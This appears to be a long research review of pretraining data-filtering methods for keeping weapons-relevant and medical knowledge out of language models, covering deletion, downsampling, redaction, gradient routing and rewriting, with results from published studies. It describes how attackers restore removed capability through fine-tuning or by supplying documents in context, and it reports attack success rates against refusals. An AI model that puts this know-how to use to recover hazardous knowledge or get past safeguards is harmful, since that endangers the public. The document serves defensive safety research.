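The small effect at Moonshot may be due to timing. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so removing data from the later stages left in place whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. The subject also matters, because a skill that overlaps heavily with one the developer wants is harder to withhold than a fact about a virus. Someone who can read code closely and find ordinary bugs is already partway to exploiting them, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding tasks that teach these skills.

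### The price in harmless science

The usual objection to deletion is that most of what it removes is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues partly addressed this in mid-training by replacing deleted documents with ones that the keywords had caught but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. A developer who can find enough safe biology text to replace the dangerous text does not have to make the model worse at biology in general. Cutting out only the dangerous passages would keep even more of the harmless text.

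However, their tests could not have detected every loss. The team tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections because these overlapped too much with the dangerous material. This was sensible, but it means nobody measured how much a filtered model could still help a virologist.

Some knowledge is useful to both doctors and attackers. One WMDP-Bio question is about which viral vector delivers genes well into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapy researchers need the answer, and an effective filter will make a model worse at providing it.

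Anthropic considered deletion as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. In its trials, removing only the directly relevant information had fairly small effects, and broader removal had mixed ones. The company concluded that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would be far less useful to scientists, and decided to rely instead on classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It gave no figures for these trials, so outsiders cannot tell how good the filters were or whether anyone replaced the deleted documents with safe ones.

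Advocates of deletion reply that not everyone needs the same model. A developer could train one model on filtered text for the general public, then continue training a copy on the deleted documents and offer it only to registered scientists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving trusted users' models access to a database of the sensitive material. Both arrangements, like Anthropic's screening, require the developer to control who has access. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, which is why deletion appeals most to open-weight developers even though it removes useful scientific knowledge from their models.

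### What an attacker can put back

Deleting a document from the corpus does not stop someone from showing it to the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When a question came with the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

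A model that can read a technical paper, plan the work and carry out parts of it supplies the competence that an attacker lacks. This makes the team's 2025 reply much weaker. The team argued that a model that merely repeats a paper adds little, because an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it. That was reasonable for a model that only answers questions.

A very capable model might be able to infer the contents of removed documents from general chemistry. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were probably too weak to do this, so its results provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Some researchers also argue that models trained without hazardous material are worse at refusing requests for it.

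Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, had become much more pessimistic by autumn 2026 and now thinks the paper was too optimistic. Filtering did stop the models from learning the material, but in his view the paper should have stressed that this is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information. He also regrets the argument that attackers could read the papers themselves, which he says relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He points out that although he can program, he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

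O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and he considers Moonshot's results weak. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He argues that open-weight developers need a way to keep a released model from learning the dangerous material, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He thinks this will take new science because scaling up the known techniques won't be enough.

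## The case for showing flagged documents less often

At the error rates in the earlier example, deleting everything a hazard classifier flags removes more than ten harmless pages for each hazardous one. A developer could instead keep a random tenth of the flagged pages, or keep them all and give each a tenth of the usual weight in training. Developers have long treated text of doubtful quality in similar ways, and some of their reasons also apply to hazardous text.

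### Two ways to give a page a tenth of its influence

A keeping rate of $w$ and a loss weight of $w$ push the model equally hard on average. Let $g_d(\theta)$ be the gradient of document $d$, which determines how training on $d$ would adjust a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $z_d$ be 1 if downsampling keeps the document and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_d \, g_d(\theta)] = w \, g_d(\theta)$$

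This holds only at a fixed point in training. After a few different updates, the two models have different parameters, so the same page would change each of them differently.

The two methods also differ in which pages the model is trained on. At a $w$ of 0.1, downsampling usually removes the veldrine page, while loss weighting always keeps it. Downsampling is therefore better at keeping out a recipe that appears on only one page. It helps much less when the recipe appears on 20 pages, because the chance that at least one of them remains is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

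Repeated pages cause a similar problem. The corpus used for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a project on aligning models from the start of pretraining, repeats some documents 2 to 7 times because of their quality. If a hazardous page appears seven times and the developer decides at random whether to keep each copy, with a 10% chance of keeping it, the page has a 52% chance of getting in at least once. The developer should make one random decision per document and apply it to every copy.

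The two methods also differ in how noisy they make training. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that sampling and weighting are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset, but that weighting gives noisier gradients than sampling when updates use small random batches, as they do in practice. The paper tested this on translation models trained with tens of millions of sentence pairs for one language and 600,000 for Romanian. Sampling the Romanian text more often made the models learn faster than weighting it more heavily, but made them more likely to overfit. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss.

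That experiment increased the influence of rare text, whereas a hazard filter would reduce the influence of about 1% of the corpus. So giving the 109,400 flagged pages a weight of 0.1 would make the gradients only about 1% noisier than downsampling them would, if all pages have gradients of similar size.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model, could matter more. Many developers use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Suppose that only flagged pages affect a parameter. A weight of 0.1 shrinks its gradients and their running average by the same factor, so each update is as large as it would be without the weight. Downsampling would still remove nine updates in ten. Most parameters respond to many kinds of text, so the cancellation would usually be partial,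 but a developer can't assume that a weight of 0.1 reduces what the model learns from flagged pages to a tenth.

### GPT-3's random filter

OpenAI used a form of downsampling in 2020 to filter web pages for GPT-3, the largest language model it had trained at the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the rule. A classifier scored each page by its resemblance to curated text such as Wikipedia and books. OpenAI kept a page with score $s$ if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with shape 9 exceeded $1 - s$. The function it used, from the NumPy software library, draws numbers from zero upwards and exceeds $x$ with probability $(1+x)^{-9}$. The chance of keeping a page is therefore

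$$P(\text{keep} \mid s) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

| Quality score | Chance of being kept |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

OpenAI chose the shape so that the corpus would consist mostly of high-scoring pages but still include some that were unlike the curated examples. Gao (2021) estimates in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that the filter still discarded about 98.7% of its input.

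EleutherAI applied the same rule to the web text in *The Pile* (2021), an open training corpus, but chose a shape of 3 to keep the amount of text it needed. With its classifier, that kept 24% of the pages, compared with 6% at a shape of 9.

Gao tested how strict such a filter should be by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text filtered at six strengths. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributes the fall to the classifier measuring quality only roughly, so that a very strict filter selects pages that score well rather than pages that are good. The share of text resembling medical abstracts also fell under strict filtering, and it began to fall sooner than the share resembling books.

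This gives developers reason to be wary of strict filtering, particularly for medical text. It is weaker evidence for random selection, because Gao used the random rule at every filtering strength and never compared it with a fixed cut-off.

### QuRating's comparison with a fixed cut-off

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, did make that comparison. They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria, such as which had more educational value. A smaller model learned from these judgments to give each page a rating $s_i$. The team then drew pages at random, without repeats, with probabilities

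$$p(d_i) \propto \exp(s_i / \tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the ratings matter. Near zero, the rule selects only the top-rated pages, and at very high values it selects pages regardless of rating. The team selected 30 billion of 260 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, and average accuracy on ten tasks.

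| Criterion | Perplexity, top pages only | Perplexity, sampled at τ = 2 | Accuracy, top pages only | Accuracy, sampled at τ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |

A model trained on randomly chosen pages had a perplexity of 8.96 and an accuracy of 44.9. Taking only the top pages made perplexity much worse on every criterion, which Wettig and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of the range of text. When pages were selected for educational value, sampling and taking only the top pages tied in average accuracy, but only sampling beat random selection on all ten tasks. Taking only the top pages also distorted the mix of topics, occupations and regions far more than sampling did on a collection of personal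 and business websites.

The temperature that worked for quality would be much too high for hazard. The team scaled the ratings to have a standard deviation of 1, so at $\tau = 2$ a page rated two standard deviations above another is only $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked in a given draw. A developer would want a much larger difference between the chances of picking a film review and a weapons protocol.

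### Changing the weights during training

More recent work adjusts loss weights while the model trains. *ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages by topic and at first raises the weight of topics that the model predicts badly. Later in training it lowers the weight of such topics, on the theory that text that is still hard to predict is probably noise. It keeps every weight at 0.1 or above so that no topic disappears.

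The results for a model with 124 million parameters were mixed. It got better at judging grammar and sentiment, but ordinary training did better on some tests of meaning. In another trial, the team scrambled the letters in every page about technology, and the full method had the best overall score. Lowering a weight can apparently limit the damage from nonsense. But a hazardous page contains something to learn, and with a minimum weight of 0.1, the model would still receive some training on it.

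Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, showed that the amount of text a model sees and how strongly it learns from that text can be adjusted separately. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general text to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on a test of school word problems from 27.7 to 38.6 and slightly improved general knowledge. Showing the model more mathematics instead gave a worse trade-off over much of the range they tested. They raised the weight of useful text rather than lowering the weight of dangerous text, and did not examine how reweighting changes the influence of harmful content.

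Loss weighting is also easy to add to a training run. *DomainPilot* (2026) points out that it leaves the training pages and their loading order unchanged, whereas changing the mixture during training can leave expensive chips waiting for data. Downsampling avoids that problem if the developer samples all the documents before training begins. *DomainPilot* also warns that a high loss can mean that a page is new to the model, noisy, difficult or simply short. None of these makes a page dangerous, so a developer would have to base the weights on a hazard score rather than on the loss.

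### The argument for hazardous pages

The best reason to keep some flagged pages is that the classifier is often wrong. In an audit for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 pages that a safety classifier had put in its most severe category. It confirmed that rating for 2.7% of them and rated 61% as benign. The false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. The audit only compares one model's ratings with another's, and the classifier covered harmful content in general rather than weapons. Still, a developer with flags like these would have good reason not to drop every flagged page.

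Keeping a small random sample also preserves variety. A model probably learns more from the first few virology lectures than from the last few of a thousand, so keeping a tenth of the lectures might preserve much more than a tenth of the benefit. A dangerous fact that appears on only one flagged page would probably drop out of the corpus, and even if it stayed, the model might not learn it from so few exposures. A developer could therefore hope to keep common, useful science while losing rare, dangerous details.

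In the example of 10 million documents, where the classifier missed 500 hazardous pages and caught 9,500, the keeping rate $w$ determines the residue:

$$\text{residue} = 500 + 9{,}500\,w$$

| Keeping rate | Hazardous pages in the corpus | Flagged harmless pages kept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (deletion) | 500 | 0 |
| 1% | 595 | 999 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 9,990 |
| 50% | 5,250 | 49,950 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 99,900 |

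If the developer keeps 10% of the flagged pages instead of dropping them all, it keeps 9,990 harmless pages and 950 hazardous ones, but still loses the other 89,910 harmless pages. Loss weighting would leave all 10,000 hazardous pages in the corpus, 9,500 of them at a tenth of the usual weight.

Because flagged pages are kept at random, every keeping rate retains about 10.5 harmless pages for each hazardous one. An intermediate rate therefore makes sense only if the harm or the benefit is not proportional to the number of pages kept. Varying the rate with the classifier's score, as OpenAI did for quality, would improve this ratio if higher scores indicated more danger.

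Random selection is also a poor safeguard against the worst pages. If ten of the 9,500 caught pages each contained a complete recipe for a weapon, keeping 10% of flagged pages at random would let at least one through 65% of the time. The developer could have a stronger model check the 10,940 flagged pages that were kept, but then it might as well have the model check all 109,400 and keep the ones that pass. Random selection is most useful when no better check is available. A stronger model is not always a better check, since Chen and colleagues got no benefit from adding one as a second step.

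Downsampling also makes a corpus harder to audit than deletion does. An auditor who finds a flagged page in the corpus needs the developer's sampling records to tell whether the page was kept on purpose or by mistake.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have downsampled hazardous documents or lowered their loss weights to improve safety. The case for doing so rests on results about quality and on arithmetic like the above.

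The closest test is by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, who worked with toxic text, personal data and badly formatted computer code. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using several treatments. One gave each sentence or line of code a loss weight of

$$w = \exp(R / \beta)$$

where the reward $R$ is lower for worse text and $\beta$ sets how much the reward matters. For toxicity, $R$ was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, so the most toxic sentences had the least influence. Wettig and colleagues note that their own sampling rule has the same effect on the training objective.

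Loss weighting only slightly reduced the amount of unwanted text the models produced, and it made them noticeably less capable. Deleting low-scoring documents was the best or second-best treatment at reducing unwanted text on all three tasks, but it reduced capability the most on the personal data and code tasks. Labeling good and bad passages with different tokens, then asking for good text after training, worked best overall. This approach, which is similar to that of Lee and colleagues, reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

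This is evidence against loss weighting for toxic text, at least in small models and with this formula. It is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, because Korbak and colleagues measured the text the models generated, not the information they retained from training.

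## The case for cutting out only the hazardous passage

On the veldrine page, the recipe is the seventh of twelve paragraphs. Downsampling either keeps or drops the whole page. A developer who could locate the recipe could remove that paragraph and train on the other eleven.

Cutting out only the hazardous passage makes sense if a few tokens carry most of the hazard in a flagged document. Rathi and Radford measured how medical text is spread across educational web pages selected by Penedo and colleagues. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Most of the remaining pages also had some medical tokens, and only 23% of all pages had none. A filter that removes whole pages therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets medical passages through. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford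 cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French despite being trained on English pages, apparently from phrases quoted in the English text.

Cutting only the flagged passage could also reduce the amount of harmless text lost to false flags. In the example of 10 million documents, the classifier wrongly flagged 99,900 harmless pages. If the developer cut one paragraph in twelve from each of them, the loss would equal about 8,300 pages. However, a classifier that scores each paragraph separately has twelve chances to wrongly flag something on a twelve-paragraph page. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all harmless paragraphs, the developer would lose as much harmless text as by dropping whole pages.

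### Masking and redaction

Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the document but ignores the model's errors in predicting them, while redaction replaces the tokens with placeholders. Rathi and Radford also ignored errors in predicting the placeholders, so the model did not learn to write them. Both methods need a classifier that scores each token instead of each page.

Suppose the eighth paragraph of the veldrine page begins, "For this reason, store the salt in a separate cupboard." With masking, the recipe stays in the model's context when it predicts this sentence, so the sentence makes sense. But training on the eighth paragraph also adjusts how the model processes everything before it. If keeping track of the poisonous gas helps the model predict the advice about cupboards, training will strengthen that ability. Redaction prevents this by removing the recipe, but the model then has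 to learn from a sentence whose reason is missing.

Redaction is also easier to audit than masking. An auditor can run the token classifier over a redacted corpus and expect to find nothing above the threshold. A masked corpus still contains the hazardous passages, so the auditor has to check that the training code ignored them.

### The medical experiment

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to test for real weapons knowledge. They counted clinical information, virology and neurology as medical and left out public health and psychology. They most wanted to preserve biology among the nearby subjects.

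The first step was to find examples of medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described the features of an autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly to it. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

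Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier. It combines a language model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether a page is about disease or computers. The 224-million-parameter classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues had used. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on labels for individual tokens.

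Rathi and Radford then trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Across this range, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in performance on medicine.

To compare models of different sizes, they converted losses into computing power. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ reaches a loss of $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_0(L)$ to reach the same loss, then

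$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For the largest models, redaction produced a slowdown by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks because it depends on extending the trend beyond the measured range. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series. The gap between 7,000 and 30 is still too wide for this imprecision to explain.

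Results were less dramatic on tests with questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance with either kind of filtering, though the token-filtered models were weaker on one set. Scores fell slightly in biology, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. The difference between the methods was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made answers 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct and 3 to 4 times less likely to be relevant or coherent, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media, while the document-filtered model mentioned contaminated food.

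Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model, and compared them with models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as the RMU models to catch up, while those trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much and those trained with redaction 13 times. Masking's weaker result than redaction's is consistent with the concern that a model learns something from flagged text it reads as context. Filtering kept its lead over unlearning as models grew, but under every method larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

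Loss masking had about a tenth of the effect when it began 40% of the way through training. This supports the suspicion that Moonshot's removals did little because they came after K3 had finished pretraining.

### From medicine to weapons

Medicine is a broad and common subject, and removing it removes most of the facts a model could use to work out a missing one. A developer worried about weapons would want to remove a much narrower set of passages from chemistry and biology. Hazardous passages are also far rarer than medical ones, so a larger share of the flags would be false positives. Rathi and Radford found that random labelling errors weakened their filter considerably.

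Their classifier identifies text *about* medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. They acknowledge that it might miss some influential tokens. A guide to growing cells in a laboratory could make a model much more useful to an attacker without mentioning a pathogen, and a token filter would probably not remove it.

Some documents also have no hazardous passage to cut. A review article might compare twenty published methods, each harmless by itself, and show an attacker which one to choose. The hazard is the comparison, so a developer who wants to remove it has to drop or rewrite most of the article.

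Experiments on models of 1.8 billion parameters are also weak evidence of what a frontier model could infer from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become less effective again at larger scales, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Confining the hazard to removable parameters

A developer can also train on the flagged text in full but control which of the model's parameters it changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra neurons to a model, direct the updates from flagged text towards them, and delete them after training. If the method works, deleting the neurons also removes the dangerous knowledge.

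Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when the classifier misses hazardous documents, such as the 500 pages in the earlier example. Cloud and colleagues propose that the extra neurons can capture some of the knowledge in these documents, an effect they call absorption. Training on flagged text about viruses makes the extra neurons specialize in that topic. When the model trains on an unflagged page about viruses, those neurons already help to predict it, so the rest of the model has less to learn from it.

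Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using stories that mentioned trees or forests as the forget set. When every such story was labelled, filtering was the hardest to undo with fine-tuning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on the forget set than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the other stories.

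A test on a model with 700 million parameters was closer to the real problem. The team routed just 20 tokens, such as "influenza" and "genome", to chosen neurons, then deleted those neurons. At first, the deletion hurt the model more on ordinary web text than on the biology documents that accompany WMDP. After brief repairs and retraining on two of the biology documents, the loss on biology was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on ordinary text was 0.03 higher. Nearly all the gap remained when the team left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the method had affected more than the words it targeted.

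*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small set of removable parameters and treats text differently depending on the classifier's confidence.

| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | All | Removable ones only |
| Confidently harmless | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
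| Uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero. The model has already practised working without them on the confidently harmless text.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model knowing less biology than either filter. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but needed 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

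They then fine-tuned each model until it knew as much biology as an unfiltered one.

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---:|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking only matched the strict filter in resistance to attack. The model trained with it also had slightly worse general knowledge, and when Shilov and colleagues corrected for that, its resistance was close to that of the weakly filtered model. The method's main benefit is that it preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, with little if any gain in resistance.

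One experiment measured absorption directly by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text left unflagged. The model was trained on 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. This share fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English, and the unflagged stories were a random sample. A real classifier tends to miss pages that look different from the ones it catches, and absorption may work less well on those.

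Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject. When the team removed half the labels, their method left as much knowledge of the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model would gain from 60% of its training. Filtering left more, equivalent to 85%. In further tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, using complete labels, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering.

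A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training two models. The developer would have to delete the module before releasing the model's weights openly. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation, and they warn that overlapping subjects may be impossible to separate cleanly. Alex Cloud co-wrote all three papers, so the method would also benefit from tests by an independent team.

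### Redaction for personal data

Developers already redact personal data, which is unusually well suited to being cut out. A phone number is short and has a recognisable format, and the sentence around it usually still makes sense without it. A model usually can't work out the number from the rest of the page either. None of this is reliably true of a hazardous recipe. Its dangerous details may look like any other temperatures and quantities, and the surrounding text may explain what they are for.

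### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Redaction deliberately keeps the text around the removed passage, and that text can contain clues to what the developer took out. If the ninth paragraph of the veldrine page says that accidents stopped once the laboratory kept its flasks below 80 degrees, replacing the seventh with a placeholder protects very little. Deleting the whole page would remove this clue, but neither method removes clues on other pages.

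Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can combine clues scattered across many training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a city labelled, for example, "City 50337". No statement gave the city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The team then asked the fine-tuned models what City 50337 was, without showing them the statements or letting them reason step by step. On average, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time. They could also often pick out a typical local food.

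Four other tasks gave mixed results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition, even when it added 883, but had trouble with more complicated functions. They learned something from individual coin flips about whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, and they could work out hidden zeros and ones from sums. When each example came from one of two functions and nothing in the text named either, models beat the baseline at identifying the pair but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them.

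The city task makes filling in a redaction look easier than it probably is. The models already knew about Paris and its location, and only had to connect that knowledge to a new label. A model that has never read the veldrine recipe has no such knowledge to draw on. The function that adds 883 is a better comparison, because the model had to work out a number that no training document stated. But Treutlein and colleagues supplied thousands of uniform clues for each hidden fact, about 5,000 per city, whereas a real corpus might contain only a handful in different forms. They concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety.

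Those models are now old, and other researchers have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later research in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour. It also cites earlier research in which models absorbed more from sources that the rest of their training data had shown to be reliable. If models also do this in pretraining, they may learn most from sources like the scientific text around a redaction.

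The medical experiment is somewhat reassuring, because models trained on all the text around the missing medical tokens still scored near chance on medical exams. But the models were small, and the filter had removed most medical content, including many of the clues. A developer who redacts only recipes leaves far more clues in place. The developer could test a redacted page by asking a strong model to fill the gap. If the model succeeds, the developer has to cut more of the page or drop it, though the model may have learned the answer elsewhere.

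## The case for rewriting the document

If a strong model can fill the gap in the redacted veldrine page, the developer could have a language model rewrite the page instead. The rewriter could remove the recipe, reword the advice about storing the salt so that it still makes sense, and leave out the remark about keeping flasks below 80 degrees. It could also help with a document that has no hazardous passage to cut, such as the review article comparing twenty methods, by describing the research without showing which method works best.

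### What a careful rewrite can keep

Writing on dangerous subjects includes harmless information that a model should learn. Pages on chemical weapons cover the people these weapons killed, the treaties that ban them and the treatment of victims. If a filter deletes these pages along with the recipes, the model will learn less history and medicine. It may also fail to warn a student who asks whether it is safe to heat veldrine.

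Rewriting could also save most of the harmless pages that a classifier flags by mistake, because the rewriter reads each page and can return a virology lecture almost unchanged. In the example of 10 million documents, a rewriter that failed to remove the hazard from 10% of the flagged hazardous pages would leave 1,450 hazardous pages in the corpus, including the 500 that the classifier missed. Keeping a random tenth of the flagged pages would leave the same number but save only 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless flagged pages, while rewriting could save nearly all of them. At a failure rate of 1%, rewriting would leave 595 hazardous pages.

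This argument is strong if the rewriter leaves harmless pages alone and removes the hazard from the others. Sometimes it can't remove the hazard without also losing something useful. "Never heat veldrine with salt" is a good safety warning, but an attacker could also learn from it how to make the gas, as with the usual advice about bleach and ammonia. Most developers would keep the warning for an ordinary household danger, but they might prefer a model that cannot give it if the danger is a weapon.

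### Rewriting by severity

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues treated each web page according to a score from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of pages using a written rubric. The team then scored the corpus with two cheaper models and gave each page the higher of the two scores, because they cared most about catching unsafe text.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---:|---|---|
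| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Keep |
| 1–3 | Mild swearing, unqualified medical advice, stereotypes, brief mentions of weapons | Rewrite |
| 4–5 | Hate speech, threats, detailed references to crime, instructions for harmful acts | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, using a prompt chosen at random from a set of styles, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, or a conversation between a parent and child. The prompts included instructions to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive and to make every sentence safe even out of context. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text.

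For the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, a model instead turned each page into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Another prompt was used to turn the dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved. Little of the original page survives beyond the subject of the request, so this method is closer to deleting the page and replacing it than to rewriting it.

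The rubric measures whether a page is suitable for a general audience, so a page with one mild swear word scores 1. A calm journal article on a dangerous technique might score 0 and enter the corpus unchanged.

Harmless pages can also score too high. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, it gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. They chose another model to score pages because the Llama models so often rated harmless ones as unsafe. But they kept Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter, and a rewriter with the same tendency might tone down pages that need no changes.

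### How often the models complied

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text, then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, every model refused almost all harmful requests. Since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate again.

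| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Same, with rewrites of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Models trained on only the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than models trained on raw text, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe text. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 points, to 5.2 points below the rate for raw text. Also marking harmful text with a special tag lowered the rate to about 8%.

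The refusals and moral lessons together lowered the rate by 13.6 points, more than the rewrites did. This is unsurprising because the test measures how often a model refuses. A developer could add the same material to a corpus after deleting every flagged page. No model in the table was trained on the refusals and moral lessons without the rewrites, so the experiment cannot show whether the rewrites were necessary.

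These figures measure compliance, not knowledge. A classifier judged whether each answer was a clear example of the harmful behaviour, but it was not instructed to check whether a recipe in the answer would work. A model that learned the veldrine recipe from a gentle textbook chapter and then refused to repeat it would count as a success.

The results on general knowledge also support rewriting less strongly than Maini and colleagues suggest. They argue that training only on the safest pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but a model trained that way averaged 42.7% across nine tests, compared with 42.8% for the one trained on raw text. Adding the rewrites raised the average to 43.5%, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 34.6% to 33.0%. Tests like these may contain few questions about the subjects of the missing pages. To find out whether rewriting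 preserves a model's knowledge of the history of lynching, for example, one would have to ask the models about it.

### Removing a fact and keeping its neighbours

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, did ask their models about the facts they wanted to keep and the facts they wanted to remove. Working at Google DeepMind, they hoped to make use of text that developers avoid because it contains private or offensive material. For each document $x$, they looked for a rewrite $y$ that meets some requirement and otherwise changes as little as possible:

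$$\min_y \Delta(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(y) = 1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two texts, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the rewrite meets the requirement, for example by containing no private information. In practice, the team prompted a language model to make the changes.

In one experiment, researchers used a model to generate 10,000 fictional companies, each with a current chief executive and a successor. They treated only the successor's name as private. They fine-tuned small Gemini models on the original data, on a version redacted by a commercial service that detects personal data, and on a version rewritten by a language model.

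| Training data | Public questions answered correctly | Private questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

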